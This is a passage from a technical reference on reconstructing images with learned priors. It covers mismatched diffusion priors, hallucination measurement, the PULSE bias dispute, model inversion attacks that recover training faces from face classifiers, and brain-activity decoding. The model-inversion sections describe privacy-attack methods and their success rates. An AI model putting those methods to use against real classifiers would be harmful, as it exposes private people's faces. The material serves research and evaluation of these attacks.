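| 1,000 steps with DPS, matched | 31.98 | 27.97 | 24.15 |
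| Untrained network | 29.09 | 25.41 | 22.79 |

A mismatched training set lowers reconstruction quality by 0.2 to 1.4 decibels. When the bedroom model reconstructs a face, early images show straight edges and box-like shapes, which gradually turn into facial features. The mismatched models still beat the untrained network in every column, so pre-training on unrelated photographs helps.

Pixel accuracy understates the harm from a mismatched model. For churches, LPIPS (lower is better) was 0.23 with the matched model and 0.36 with the face model. The lead over DPS is also partly due to a difference in computing time. When both methods ran the network about 1,000 times per face, DPS was slightly ahead, with 32.27 decibels against 31.86.

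Jia and colleagues also changed only the prior, using DPS with full-length models to remove a complex blur. Accuracy on face images fell from 24.88 decibels with the face model to 23.57 with the bedroom model and 22.38 with the church model. On bedroom and church images, mismatched models lowered accuracy by about half a decibel or less, though LPIPS again got noticeably worse.

### Why the wrong prior can work

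Jia and colleagues give two explanations. One is that enough measurements outweigh the prior. They model the prior as a collection of M candidate images, each with a weight and a small amount of variation around it. The probability of choosing any candidate other than the one that best fits the measurements is then at most

C M e^(−δm)

Here m is the number of measured values, δ is the gap in misfit per measured value between the best candidate and the next best, and C limits how much the prior's weights can differ. Changing the prior affects only C, while the exponential term shrinks rapidly as m grows.

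Suppose there are a billion candidates and δ is 0.01. Random inpainting of a 256 × 256 colour picture leaves about 59,000 measured values. Even if the bedroom model gave some bedrooms e^500 times the weight of the correct face, the bound would be around e^(−69), which is practically zero. Enlarging a 16 × 16 picture instead provides only 768 measured values. Even with equal weights, the bound is then far above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

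To check the gap, they took photographs with 70% of their pixels missing and compared the remaining pixels with the other photographs in the same dataset. The closest other photograph differed by a mean squared error of 0.22 to 0.28 on average, with pixel values from −1 to 1. This shows that different photographs are easy to tell apart. It's weaker evidence that two versions of one face can be told apart, such as with and without a faint scar, because they differ at only a few pixels.

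The bound also requires the correct image to be among the prior's candidates. The two-pixel generator, for example, could never return (8, 5), however many features it received. Jia and colleagues' models probably avoid this problem because their starting noise has as many values as the picture, as does the code of the invertible model that Asim and colleagues trained on faces.

Their other explanation is that all photographs share local structure, so a model of bedrooms can help fill the small gaps between known pixels in a face. They measured how strongly pixel values are correlated at different distances in generated pictures. At a distance of eight pixels, the correlation was 0.78 for the three-step face model and 0.76 for the three-step bedroom model. The two models' correlation curves are almost identical, but any two curves that fall smoothly with distance will look similar, so the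 match supports the explanation without proving it.

### When mismatch does harm

Both explanations break down when the missing pixels form one large hole. Jia and colleagues cut square holes out of church pictures and filled them with three-step models:

| Width of the hole, as a share of the picture | Church prior | Face prior | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25.28 | 22.42 | 2.86 |
| 40% | 22.31 | 19.20 | 3.11 |
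| 50% | 19.09 | 16.81 | 2.28 |
| 60% | 17.27 | 15.35 | 1.92 |

The smallest hole covers 9% of the picture, yet using the wrong prior lowers reconstruction quality twice as much with that hole as when 70% of the pixels are missing at random. The gap between the face and church models shrinks for the largest holes because the church model also fills them poorly. With the largest hole, the face model filled part of a church with something that looked like a face.

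Strong noise has a similar effect. For faces with 70% of the pixels missing, reconstructions with the mismatched prior are 1.2 decibels worse than with the matched prior at the lowest noise level and 3.6 decibels worse at the highest. DPS with a full matched model does best at the highest noise level.

Mismatched priors also did more harm outside photography. In a simulated black-hole imaging task, replacing the matched prior with one from a different physical problem lowered reconstruction quality by 8.1 decibels for DPS and 4.1 for the search over starting noise. Jia and colleagues suggest that scientific images from different fields share less local structure than photographs do.

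Jia and colleagues didn't test feature inversion, so applying their results to it is an inference. Inverting early layers resembles random inpainting, since their features constrain every part of the picture. Inverting deep layers is closer to filling the large hole, because many different pictures have nearly the same deep features. A mismatched prior should then do little harm at early layers and a great deal at late ones.

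### Mismatched priors on CLIP features

An experiment in *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) supports this inference. Their method, a successor to Zhang and colleagues' search, guides every denoising step. One correction per step is not enough for a deep encoder, so the method repeats each step several times, adding a little noise back between repeats. It also applies momentum to the corrections.

Lei and colleagues inverted several layers of a CLIP vision transformer for 30 photographs. The table compares the priors by LPIPS.

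| Prior | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.071 | 0.091 | 0.261 | 0.513 | 0.590 |
| Untrained network | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.078 | 0.214 | 0.602 |
| StyleGAN, trained on faces or ImageNet to suit the picture | 0.147 | 0.056 | 0.135 | 0.431 | 0.579 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.049 | 0.037 | 0.047 | 0.097 | 0.186 |
| Diffusion model of bedrooms | 0.028 | 0.043 | 0.157 | 0.394 | 0.494 |

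At layers 0 and 3, the bedroom model does about as well as Stable Diffusion, and the untrained network does better than both. From layer 6 onwards, Stable Diffusion is clearly the best. The bedroom model does much worse than Stable Diffusion at these layers, and at layers 6 and 9 it also does worse than the untrained network. So a learned prior can be worse than a hand-designed one when it was trained on the wrong images.

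The harm probably grows in later layers because different pictures have increasingly similar features there, which corresponds to a smaller δ in Jia and colleagues' bound. A shrinking number of features can't be the cause, since every layer of this encoder outputs at least as many numbers as the image has colour values.

The experiment is small, and the two diffusion models differ in more than the subject of their training pictures. Stable Diffusion learned from a far larger collection, which may help even where the subject matter matches. Matching the subject also isn't enough, since StyleGAN scored poorly even though its training images suited each picture more closely than Stable Diffusion's did.

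Lei and colleagues also combined their method with a decoder trained on ImageNet, using the decoder's output as the starting image. At layer 12, the decoder alone scored highest for structure, with a multi-scale SSIM of 0.744 compared with 0.674 for the diffusion method. But its LPIPS, where lower is better, was 0.362, about twice the diffusion method's 0.186. The combination had a multi-scale SSIM of 0.726 and an LPIPS of 0.169, keeping most of the decoder's structural accuracy while adding realistic detail.

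Without a comparison to Zhang and colleagues' method, the size of the improvement is unknown. Reconstructing images from harder layers is some evidence of progress, although CLIP may also be easier to invert than the classifiers in the earlier study.

A newer approach avoids approximate guidance by making the features an input to the diffusion model during training. *Dino Forcing Flow Models* (2026) trains image generators that predict DINOv2 features as they remove noise. Replacing the predicted features with those of a real photograph makes the generator reconstruct that photograph. Two such generators reached 16.9 and 14.3 decibels, with SSIM scores of 0.48 and 0.44, so the pictures keep much of the local structure but are far from exact copies. The approach is less convenient than guidance because a generator trained with DINOv2 features can't invert another encoder.

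### Measuring hallucination

None of these scores separates an invented object from a blurred one. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination as meaningful content that the reconstruction method adds or strongly amplifies, and that is unfaithful to the original in a way the measurement doesn't justify. By this definition, blur and missing texture are errors but not hallucinations. The paper also distinguishes visible artefacts, such as distorted structures, from plausible details that only a comparison with the original can expose.

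They attribute the problem to the split between the two terms of the guided score. The prior term adds content, and the measurement term then corrects it. If the measurement hardly depends on some detail, such as glasses frames on a heavily blurred face, the correction leaves that detail in place.

Their remedy changes only the prior's part of each step. It moves a short distance from the current noisy image, opposite to the direction in which the prior would change it, and computes the prior's change from there. It then applies that change to the current noisy image. This is meant to make the change more conservative and less dependent on the exact starting point.

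Jin and colleagues compared this method with ordinary DPS on 1,000 faces for each type of damage. Three people judged each pair of reconstructions, once without the original photograph and once with it. The table gives the number of faces for which a majority preferred one method over the other.

| Damage | Without the original: new method / DPS / tie | With the original: new method / DPS / tie |
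|---|---|---|
| Square hole | 68 / 6 / 926 | 102 / 10 / 888 |
| Gaussian blur | 7 / 6 / 987 | 25 / 4 / 971 |
| Motion blur | 2 / 4 / 994 | 23 / 5 / 972 |

The paper's abstract reports that, for square holes, the new method won 91.9% of the cases that weren't ties. That figure is correct, but it covers only 74 of the 1,000 faces because the judges usually saw no clear difference. On blurred ImageNet photographs, they preferred the new method in 8 cases and DPS in 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

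For both kinds of blur, the judges showed a clear preference only when they could see the original. In real uses of feature inversion there is no original to compare with, so a viewer would probably miss the same errors.

Images with hallucinated details can also score well on measures of realism. For square holes, the new method raised accuracy from 19.72 to 20.40 decibels, while FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures (lower is better), worsened from 45.4 to 50.4. Jin and colleagues observe that DPS can produce sharp, convincing faces with altered features, but their study measures which reconstruction people find more faithful, not how often either method hallucinates. Counting the false details in each picture would measure this.

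### PULSE and the dispute over its cause

A prior can also produce the same kind of false detail for a whole group of people. The best-known case is *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020), which predates diffusion priors. It enlarged low-resolution faces by searching StyleGAN's latent codes for a sharp face that matched the input when shrunk. In June 2020, a Twitter user gave the system a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it returned the face of a white man.

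Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, attributed the result to StyleGAN's training photographs, which showed mostly white people. He said the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, then a leader of Google's AI ethics team, objected to blaming the harms of machine learning on biased data alone. The artist Mario Klingemann reported that starting the search from different random codes gave more varied faces, which suggests the search contributed too. PULSE's developers thought the bias probably came from the training data but did not rule out other causes.

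In the two-pixel example, the training data and the reconstruction method together bias the result. A search for the likeliest image always returns (8, 2) because that image is more common in the training set. Sampling would return (2, 8) in proportion to its share of the training set, but it would still give the wrong image in 70% of the cases where the original was (2, 8).

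## Recovering training faces from a classifier with an auxiliary dataset

In *model inversion*, someone with access to a trained classifier, such as a face recogniser, tries to recover images that resemble the private photographs it was trained on. Unlike PULSE, which started from a small picture of one particular face, model inversion starts without a picture. *Model Inversion Attacks*, a survey by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), extends the definition to inferring sensitive characteristics that a model represents.

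### A person instead of a picture

The attacker has only a label, such as a person's name, rather than the features of one image, and looks for an image that the classifier confidently assigns to that label. This is close to activation maximisation of an output neuron, but the result also has to look like the person.

*Revealing Unintentional Information Leakage in Low-Dimensional Facial Portrait Representations* (Anderson and Martinetz, 2025) also studies privacy, but through feature inversion. It reconstructs a portrait from 32 or 40 numbers that should describe only the portrait's abstract attributes, so the result can be compared with one original. A class in a face classifier has no single original, because the classifier is trained on many photographs of each person. FaceScrub, a dataset often used in research on recovering faces from classifiers, has about 64 training photographs for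 each of its 530 people, and any image that shows the right person counts as a success.

Bayes' rule separates the two sources of information. For an image x and a person y,

p(x|y) ∝ p(y|x) p(x)

The classifier supplies p(y|x), but the prior p(x) has to come from elsewhere because the training photographs are private. Most methods learn it from an *auxiliary dataset* of public images.

Suppose that 1% of the public faces have a scar on the chin and 80% have dark hair, independently of each other. The classifier recognises one person by the scar and ignores hair, giving that person a probability of 0.9 for a face with the scar and 0.001 for a face without it. The share of faces with the scar then rises from 1% to

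0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.99) ≈ 90%

while the share with dark hair stays at 80%. A recovered face will probably have both. The scar leaked from the classifier, but the hair came from the public photographs and would be dark even if the person were blond.

### The first attacks, without a learned prior

Fredrikson and colleagues introduced model inversion in 2014, inferring patients' genetic markers from a linear model used in personalised medicine. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart applied it to face recognition in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*. They reported recovering recognisable faces from a person's name and access to the model, and concluded that simple countermeasures could prevent such attacks with a negligible loss of usefulness.

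Their hand-designed prior was a set of filters that removed noise and sharpened the image. It worked only for simple models. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, describe the faces as blurry and hardly recognisable, although identification rates were well above chance. When they ran a prior-free version of the attack on deep networks, it produced meaningless patterns that the classifier still assigned to the right person. Mahendran and Vedaldi had seen the same failure when they inverted AlexNet's class scores with too weak a penalty.

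### A decoder trained on other people's faces

Yang, Chang and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, replaced the hand-designed prior with a decoder trained on images from outside the classifier's training set, each paired with the classifier's output for it. They therefore needed neither the private photographs nor the classifier's derivatives. Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained their decoders on the classifier's own training set, which an attacker doesn't have.

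They first reconstructed individual photographs from a FaceScrub classifier's full list of scores, which is feature inversion, and compared three auxiliary datasets:

| Auxiliary dataset | Relation to the private photographs | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| The half of FaceScrub not used to train the classifier | Same 530 people | Best |
| CelebA, 195,727 photographs of 9,881 people | Other people's faces | Still fairly accurate |
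| CIFAR10, 60,000 pictures of animals and vehicles | No faces | Poor |

The decoder's training data from CelebA excluded 296 celebrities who also appeared in FaceScrub, so the decoder reconstructed people it had never seen. In a similar test with handwritten digits, a decoder trained on five of the ten digits reconstructed the other five fairly well.

Yang and colleagues show these results only as pictures. They attribute the failure with CIFAR10 to the classifier, which may extract too little from an image of a frog or a ship for its scores to be informative. Another possible cause is that the decoder wasn't trained on faces. Changing the auxiliary dataset changes both the images and the scores that the decoder learns from, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

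Training the decoder on public images from CelebA as well as the classifier's own training photographs reduced the reconstruction error on new photographs of the same people from 0.1072 to 0.0083. Training the classifier and decoder together, so that the classifier's scores became easier to decode, gave almost the same error, 0.0085, but lowered the classifier's accuracy from 78.3% to 76.8%.

Photographs of strangers probably help so much, even when photographs of the right people are available, partly because a classifier tends to give more confident scores to photographs it was trained on. A decoder that learns only from those scores is poorly prepared for the scores of new photographs. CelebA supplies many examples of less confident scores, as well as about eight times as many faces.

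The decoder relied more on typical faces when it had less information from the classifier. For example, it reconstructed a face photographed from the side as facing the front when given the 10 or 50 largest scores, but as facing the side when given 100.

In strict model inversion, the attacker specifies only which person to reconstruct. Yang and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct public photographs from the classifier's top class and its confidence, then used it to generate a face for each of the 530 classes. The faces were recognisable and always frontal, although the private photographs showed many angles. Each face approximates an expected pre-image, here roughly the average of the public faces that the classifier confuses with that person, so it can resemble the person without containing any detail from a private photograph.

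*Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that attacks with a trained decoder, like this one, were generally thought to have low accuracy. It proposes a new way of training them.

### A generator trained on public photographs

Zhang and colleagues trained a generator on public faces and searched its codes z for a face G(z) that minimised

L_prior(z) − λ log C(G(z))

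Here C is the probability that the classifier assigns to the chosen person, and L_prior is low when the generator's discriminator rates the face as realistic. The method resembles the search that Nguyen and colleagues used to visualise neurons, but its prior is learned from faces. During the generator's training, an extra term encouraged different codes to produce different features in the target classifier. Without this term, the classifier might not distinguish between the generated faces.

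The private photographs were 30,000 pictures of 1,000 people in CelebA, and the public ones showed other people from the same collection. Zhang and colleagues counted a result as successful if a second classifier, trained to recognise the same 1,000 people, assigned it to the right person. They compared the full method with one that used the classifier without a prior and one that used the generator without the classifier. They also tested cases where the attacker already had a damaged photograph of the person. The table gives success rates for their most accurate type of face recogniser.

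| What the attacker already has | Classifier only | Generator only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 46% |
| A blurred photograph | 1% | 6% | 51% |
| A photograph with the centre of the face covered | 12% | 34% | 82% |
| A photograph with all identifying features covered | 11% | 20% | 64% |

The generator alone produces realistic faces, but of the wrong people. In the third row, which has the highest success rate at 82%, the generator alone reaches 34% from the visible parts of the face, and the classifier accounts for the other 48 points. The classifier adds 44 to 48 points in every row, so the extra success in the lower rows comes almost entirely from the photograph and the generator.

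The amount of public data had little effect. For a VGG16 classifier, the success rate fell from 78% to 72% when the number of people in the public CelebA set fell from 1,000 to 100. With PubFig83, a different collection of 83 people, more of whom wear sunglasses, it was 48%. Aligning and cropping those photographs raised it to 67%, five points below the CelebA set with a similar number of people, so much of the gap between the collections came from framing.

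These figures closely match those for a photograph with a covered centre, so the attacker in this test probably had such a photograph. If so, the figures understate how much the public dataset matters when the attacker has only a name.

### Reducing the gap between public and private images

*Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (2023) describes the earlier results as underwhelming, especially when public and private images differ greatly. Researchers have tried several ways to reduce this gap.

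Some attacks use the target classifier while training the generator. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, from 2021, describes KEDMI, a method that uses the classifier to tailor the generator to the private classes. PLG-MI, from 2023, uses the classifier to label public photographs with the private classes they most resemble. A generator trained on these labels learns a separate range of faces for each class. Both methods make better use of photographs of lookalikes without adding any of the target people.

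Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) took almost the opposite approach in *Plug & Play Attacks*, making the prior less dependent on the classifier so that one ready-made generator could be used for many targets. Their method, PPA, uses StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, a varied set of 70,000 faces from Flickr. It also applies random transformations to the images, as Olah and colleagues did when visualising neurons, to discourage patterns that merely fool the classifier.

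A general-purpose generator may still be unable to produce a particular private face. IF-GMI, a method from 2024, therefore also searches over values in the middle layers of StyleGAN2, which widens the range of possible images. In *Pseudo-Private Data Guided Model Inversion Attacks*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) adjust the generator so that it is more likely to produce faces similar to the most promising ones already recovered, which they treat as stand-ins for private photographs. But if those first faces fool the classifier without resembling the real person, this step could reinforce the error.

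*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) instead adjusts the classifier's gradient, which can point towards noise-like changes as well as towards other natural images. It averages gradients over several nearby versions of an image to favour the natural directions. The earlier comparison of robust and standard encoders showed that such directions can make an inversion much more recognisable.

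The newest work still uses the same public face images. In its tests of PPA and IF-GMI, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) uses a generator trained on FFHQ and notes that FFHQ shares no people with the private datasets, FaceScrub and CelebA. If the generator had been trained on photographs of the target people, it could produce their faces without information from the classifier, so a good likeness would not show that the classifier leaked anything.

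### When a second classifier accepts the wrong face

Scoring with a second classifier, as Zhang and colleagues did, became the standard way to evaluate these attacks. They required it to differ from the target because recovered images might contain meaningless features that only the target responds to. The second classifier catches some of these features. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs*, a 2024 survey, notes that images the target classifies with high confidence can score low with another model.

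But patterns that fool one network often fool others trained on similar data for the same task. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, therefore rechecked 27 combinations of attack, classifier and dataset. For faces, they used Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model that accepts images and text, to judge whether each recovered face showed the same person as four real photographs of the target. On real FaceScrub photographs, Gemini classified 93.8% of matching pairs and 4.4% of non-matching pairs as the same person.

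Success rates measured with Gemini were below 80% in all 27 cases, including several where the second classifier gave rates above 90%. For PPA on a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, the second classifier accepted 91.4% of the faces and Gemini accepted 28.4%.

Ho and colleagues report false-positive rates of up to 99%, meaning that the second classifier accepted up to 99% of the images Gemini rejected. The share of reported successes that are wrong is a different measure and can be far lower. The 99% rate was for PLG-MI, where Gemini rejected only 26% of the images, so about 26% of the reported successes were wrong. For PPA on ResNet-18, the false-positive rate was lower, at 90%, but about 71% of the reported successes were wrong.

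The second classifier also accepted images at nearly the same rate whether Gemini had accepted or rejected them. In the PPA case, it accepted 95% of the images Gemini accepted and 90% of those Gemini rejected. For KEDMI on a VGG16 classifier, the figures were 75% and 70%. Two evaluation methods can therefore give similar overall success rates but differ on which images succeeded.

Ho and colleagues attribute the false positives to adversarial features. As a control, they gave random FFHQ faces random FaceScrub names. The second classifier accepted 0.9% of these, compared with 89% of the recovered faces that had failed the identity check. This shows that the recovered faces are far from random, but not that adversarial features caused the false positives. A recovered face could have the person's real hairline and beard but the wrong nose, and a classifier might accept it because of the hairline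 and beard. Real photographs of lookalikes would have been a stricter control.

Gemini can also be wrong, so Ho and colleagues asked people to check 300 recovered images. Four people judged each image, and the researchers kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. With human judgement as the reference, the second classifier's false-positive rate was 43.7%. This is much lower than most of the rates based on Gemini, but the standard score still accepts many faces that people reject. Gemini's false-positive rate was 15.1% in one comparison with people and 22.9% in another.

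The choice of score can also change which defence looks better. One defence keeps the early layers of a publicly pre-trained network fixed, and another removes some of the shortcuts between layers. The second classifier accepted fewer faces when the early layers were fixed (34% against 43%), but Gemini accepted fewer when the shortcuts were removed (19% against 25%).

### What leaked and what the public photographs supplied

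Ho and colleagues also give the clearest numbers on the choice of public dataset. The two rows in each pair below use the same attack and classifier.

| Attack and private photographs | Public images | Gemini accepts | Second classifier accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEDMI, CelebA | Other people in CelebA | 69.5% | 73.1% |
| KEDMI, CelebA | FFHQ | 38.1% | 42.5% |
| PLG-MI, CelebA | Other people in CelebA | 73.7% | 98.7% |
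| PLG-MI, CelebA | FFHQ | 48.5% | 88.7% |
| IF-GMI, FaceScrub | FFHQ | 34.5% | 95.9% |
| IF-GMI, FaceScrub | MetFaces, 1,336 faces from works of art | 1.6% | 72.5% |

Replacing CelebA with FFHQ lowers Gemini's success rate by 25 to 31 points, although the classifier holds the same information about its training photographs. A success rate therefore measures what an attacker can recover with a particular public dataset, and a low rate doesn't prove that a classifier is safe. FFHQ is probably the more realistic test, since an attacker would rarely have the other half of the private collection. Gu and Chen point out in *GAN-Based Domain Inference Attack* that an attacker may not know what a classifier is for, and so may not know which kind of images to collect.

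The last row shows that the standard score can be very misleading. When the generator is trained on paintings and other artworks, the success rate measured with the second classifier is still 72.5%, but Gemini detects almost no likeness.

To separate what the classifier leaks from what the prior supplies, one can compare faces from the full attack with faces from the same generator when the search ignores the classifier. Zhang and colleagues found a success rate of 0% without the classifier and 46% with it. But only the full attack optimises images against a classifier, so only its images are likely to contain patterns that fool the second classifier, which measures success. Such patterns may explain some of the 46-point gain. People, or a model that hasn't trained on the private photographs, should score both sets of faces.

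Ho and colleagues didn't test the generator alone, so the nearest substitute is the rate at which Gemini wrongly matched real photographs of different people, which was 4.4%. When attacks used CelebA as the public dataset, Gemini accepted 66% to 80% of the recovered faces. None of the target people were in the public photographs, so much of the likeness must have come from the classifier. The evidence is weaker for PPA on FaceScrub, where Gemini accepted 27% to 47% of the faces, because it also accepted up to 22.9% of recovered faces that people had rejected.

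The attack mostly recovers the general appearance of a class. Zhang and colleagues also attacked digit classifiers trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training image can affect the model. Even under strict limits, the attack did better than the generator alone, since a class's typical appearance doesn't depend on a single image. Each class in a face recogniser is one person, so its general appearance is itself private. They also attacked a chest X-ray classifier, where the appearance of a class shows what a disease looks like and need not reveal anything about a patient.

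Comparing the full attack with the generator alone also shows how much the classifier contributes to single details. Without a damaged photograph to start from, the full attack correctly identified whether a person wore glasses 90% of the time, and whether the person was male 74% of the time. The generator alone scored 78% on glasses, probably because most people in CelebA don't wear them, and 51% on sex. The classifier therefore added 23 points for sex and 12 for glasses, even though the attack was more accurate on glasses.

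## Reconstructing seen images from brain activity

Brain decoding adds a step before feature inversion. A person in a scanner looks at a picture, and a model estimates from the recorded brain activity which features a neural network would compute for that picture. A second model then turns the estimated features into an image. The estimates contain errors, so the image depends more on the prior than it does when an encoder supplies exact features. The extra step also lets researchers test the prior directly by replacing the brain activity with meaningless data and seeing what the method still produces.

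### Translator, features and generator

Most of this research uses functional MRI, which records activity in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) divides the methods into three parts. The *translator*, usually a linear regression, uses the voxels to predict the *features* that a network such as VGG19 or CLIP computes for the viewed picture. The *generator* turns the predicted features into an image.

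"Spurious reconstruction from brain activity" tests two methods from 2023 that use text-to-image diffusion models: StableDiffusionReconstruction, by Takagi and Nishimoto, and Brain-Diffuser, by Ozcelik and VanRullen. It compares them with iCNN, which Shen and colleagues published in 2019.

| Method | Features | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| iCNN | Several layers of VGG19 | Search over the codes of a trained decoder |
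| StableDiffusionReconstruction | Autoencoder features of the picture, CLIP features of its captions | Stable Diffusion |
| Brain-Diffuser | Autoencoder features of the picture, CLIP features of the picture and its captions | Versatile Diffusion |

Both diffusion methods need captions only for training. Each training picture has five captions, and the translator learns to predict the average of their CLIP features from brain activity. At test time, the autoencoder features give a rough image, which the diffusion model reworks, guided by the CLIP features.

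The prior in iCNN is also learned, so the comparison is between two kinds of learned prior. Its generator is a decoder that Dosovitskiy and Brox trained in 2016, and iCNN searches for the code whose image best matches the predicted VGG19 features. Nguyen and colleagues used the same kind of search to visualise neurons. iCNN compares the image with the predicted features throughout the search, whereas the diffusion methods take the features as input and never compare the finished image with them.

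### Results on two datasets

The diffusion methods were first reported with results on the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which has up to 30,000 recordings from each of eight people looking at everyday photographs. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated those tests, then ran all three methods on Deeprecon, a dataset with about 8,000 recordings per person. Deeprecon's test photographs come from different categories than its training photographs, and it also has artificial test images, such as simple geometric shapes, that have no counterpart in training. Deeprecon had no captions, so the team paid crowd workers to write five for each training picture. The team used one person's recordings from each dataset.

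On NSD, Brain-Diffuser captured most of the layout and content of the test pictures. StableDiffusionReconstruction did slightly worse than in its original paper but still captured the content, and iCNN captured the main structures. On Deeprecon, both diffusion methods still produced realistic pictures, but these were much less accurate. Even when the test picture was a plain shape, they produced a realistic picture that looked very different. iCNN's reconstructions were faithful on both datasets.

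Shirakawa and colleagues judged this comparison by eye, and they weren't neutral, because two of them, Majima and Kamitani, had helped develop iCNN in the 2019 study that also produced Deeprecon. Deeprecon also has far fewer recordings per person, which could hurt one translator more than another. iCNN differs from the diffusion methods in its translator, features and generator, so the comparison doesn't show which of these explains its success. The team examined these parts separately in other tests.

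### Convincing pictures from shuffled activity

Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures for each test image and presented the one most similar to the original. To find out how much this selection contributes to the results, Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled each voxel's values across the test images in the NSD recordings, independently of the other voxels. This removed all information about which picture the person had seen.

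The first test used shuffled data only for the autoencoder features and kept the real data for the caption features. The best of five outputs often looked plausible. The second test used shuffled data for both, and picking the best of five again produced convincing matches. Brain activity can't have contributed anything to these matches, so the similarity must come from the method and from choosing the best output.

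The published pictures are selected examples, so they show that such matches occur but not how often. The criticism applies to only one of the two methods, because Brain-Diffuser's developers hadn't selected outputs this way. Takagi and Nishimoto changed their practice in a 2023 follow-up paper, generating five images and showing three chosen at random. This removes the selection effect from the displayed pictures but doesn't change the translator or the generator.

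### Testing the generator without the brain

A *recovery check* tests the generator without using brain activity. Shirakawa and colleagues computed a picture's true features and gave them to the generator, as if the translator had made no errors. With iCNN, the result closely resembled the original. With the diffusion methods, it had similar content but looked clearly different. A better translator couldn't correct this difference, because the generator already had the true features.

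When they also tested Brain-Diffuser's features one type at a time, the autoencoder features gave images very similar to the originals, while the CLIP features gave images that deviated strongly. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to happen in the second stage, when the diffusion model turns a rough but faithful image into a sharp one that matches the CLIP features.

Despite this result, CLIP's image features may still contain the missing detail. Fort and Whitaker recovered the main objects, layout and colours of photographs from such features by searching for an image whose features matched. A generator that only takes the features as input may not use all the information in them. Caption features are more limited, since a caption such as "a plane on a runway" doesn't specify where the plane is in the picture.

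The same check on single layers of VGG19 compares three of the priors from earlier in this reference on identical features:

| Prior | Deepest layer (of 19) with reasonable recovery |
|---|---|
| Total variation, searching over pixels | About the 11th |
| Untrained network (Deep Image Prior) | 13th |
| Trained decoder of Dosovitskiy and Brox | 15th |

These limits are rough because they rest on three example pictures judged by eye, but they suggest that each stronger prior extends recovery by about two layers and that even the weakest is enough for the first half of the network. Since iCNN matches several layers at once, its prior has relatively little effect on the reconstruction when the features are accurate.

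### Testing the translator without the generator

A separate problem with the translator starts with the choice of pictures. Shirakawa and colleagues mapped the caption features of NSD's photographs with UMAP, a technique that places similar items close together. The map showed about 40 clusters, and a single word such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis" could describe each one. The test photographs fell into the same clusters as the training photographs, and many had a close match in the training set, with the same subject and a similar layout. Deeprecon's training and test pictures overlapped much less.

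The team estimated the number of clusters by looking at the map, so 40 is approximate, but it helps to explain the matches from shuffled activity. Suppose the test pictures and the method's outputs fall evenly and at random into 40 kinds. One output would then match the original's kind 2.5% of the time, and at least one of five independent outputs would match 1 − (39/40)⁵, or about 12%, of the time. Five outputs made from the same shuffled data share their predicted features, so the real figure is probably between the two. Among 1,000 test pictures, there would be between 25 and 120 matches that could be shown as examples.

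Next, the team tested whether the translator could identify a test picture. They compared the predicted features with the true features of the test picture and of all 8,859 training pictures, and counted a success when the test picture was the closest. The test is demanding, because guessing succeeds only once in 8,860 attempts and the training set contains many close matches. The success rate was nearly 0% for CLIP features but moderate for the middle layers of VGG19 with recordings of the same person, so the brain activity did contain information about individual pictures.

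The strongest evidence comes from a test in which Shirakawa and colleagues removed one whole cluster, such as the skiing photographs, from the training set and then predicted the features of its pictures. They compared each prediction with the average features of all 40 clusters. As a control, they trained on the same number of pictures without excluding any cluster. Accuracy was much lower for every cluster when it was left out of the translator's training. In many cases it was 0%, below the 2.5% expected from guessing, because the predictions moved towards clusters that were in the training set.

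This test used no generator, so a diffusion model can't be the cause. The control also removes the doubts about the Deeprecon comparison, because both conditions used the same person, scanner and amount of data.

### Output dimension collapse

Shirakawa and colleagues trace the failure to a property of linear regression. Let each row of the matrix X contain the brain activity for one of N training pictures, and let the same row of Y contain that picture's features. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ on large weights, gives the weights

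W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

For new brain activity x, the predicted features are

ŷ = Wᵀx = Yᵀm = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

where m = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x and yᵢ are the features of training picture i. The new brain activity affects only the weights m. Every prediction is therefore a weighted sum of the training features and lies in their *span*, the set of all such sums.

Suppose there are three features and every training picture has either (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0). Each prediction then has the form (m₁, m₂, 0), so a new picture's features (0, 0, 1) cannot be predicted, however clear the brain signal is. Shirakawa and colleagues call this *output dimension collapse*.

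Real pictures within a cluster vary a little in every direction, so the strict limit often doesn't apply. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) note in *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures, that the span of the training features excludes anything only if there are fewer training pictures than features. They argue that in practice the regression shrinks its predictions towards the few directions in which the training features vary most.

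To see how strong this effect can be, suppose a voxel records one feature's value plus noise with variance 0.25, and the feature has mean zero and variance v across the training pictures. With plenty of data and a negligible penalty, the regression multiplies the recorded value by v / (v + 0.25). A feature that separates the clusters might have v = 1, which gives a factor of 0.8. A feature that hardly varies might have v = 0.01, which gives a factor of about 0.04, so if its value in a new picture is 1, the average prediction is about 0.04. More training pictures of the same kinds wouldn't help, because v would stay the same.

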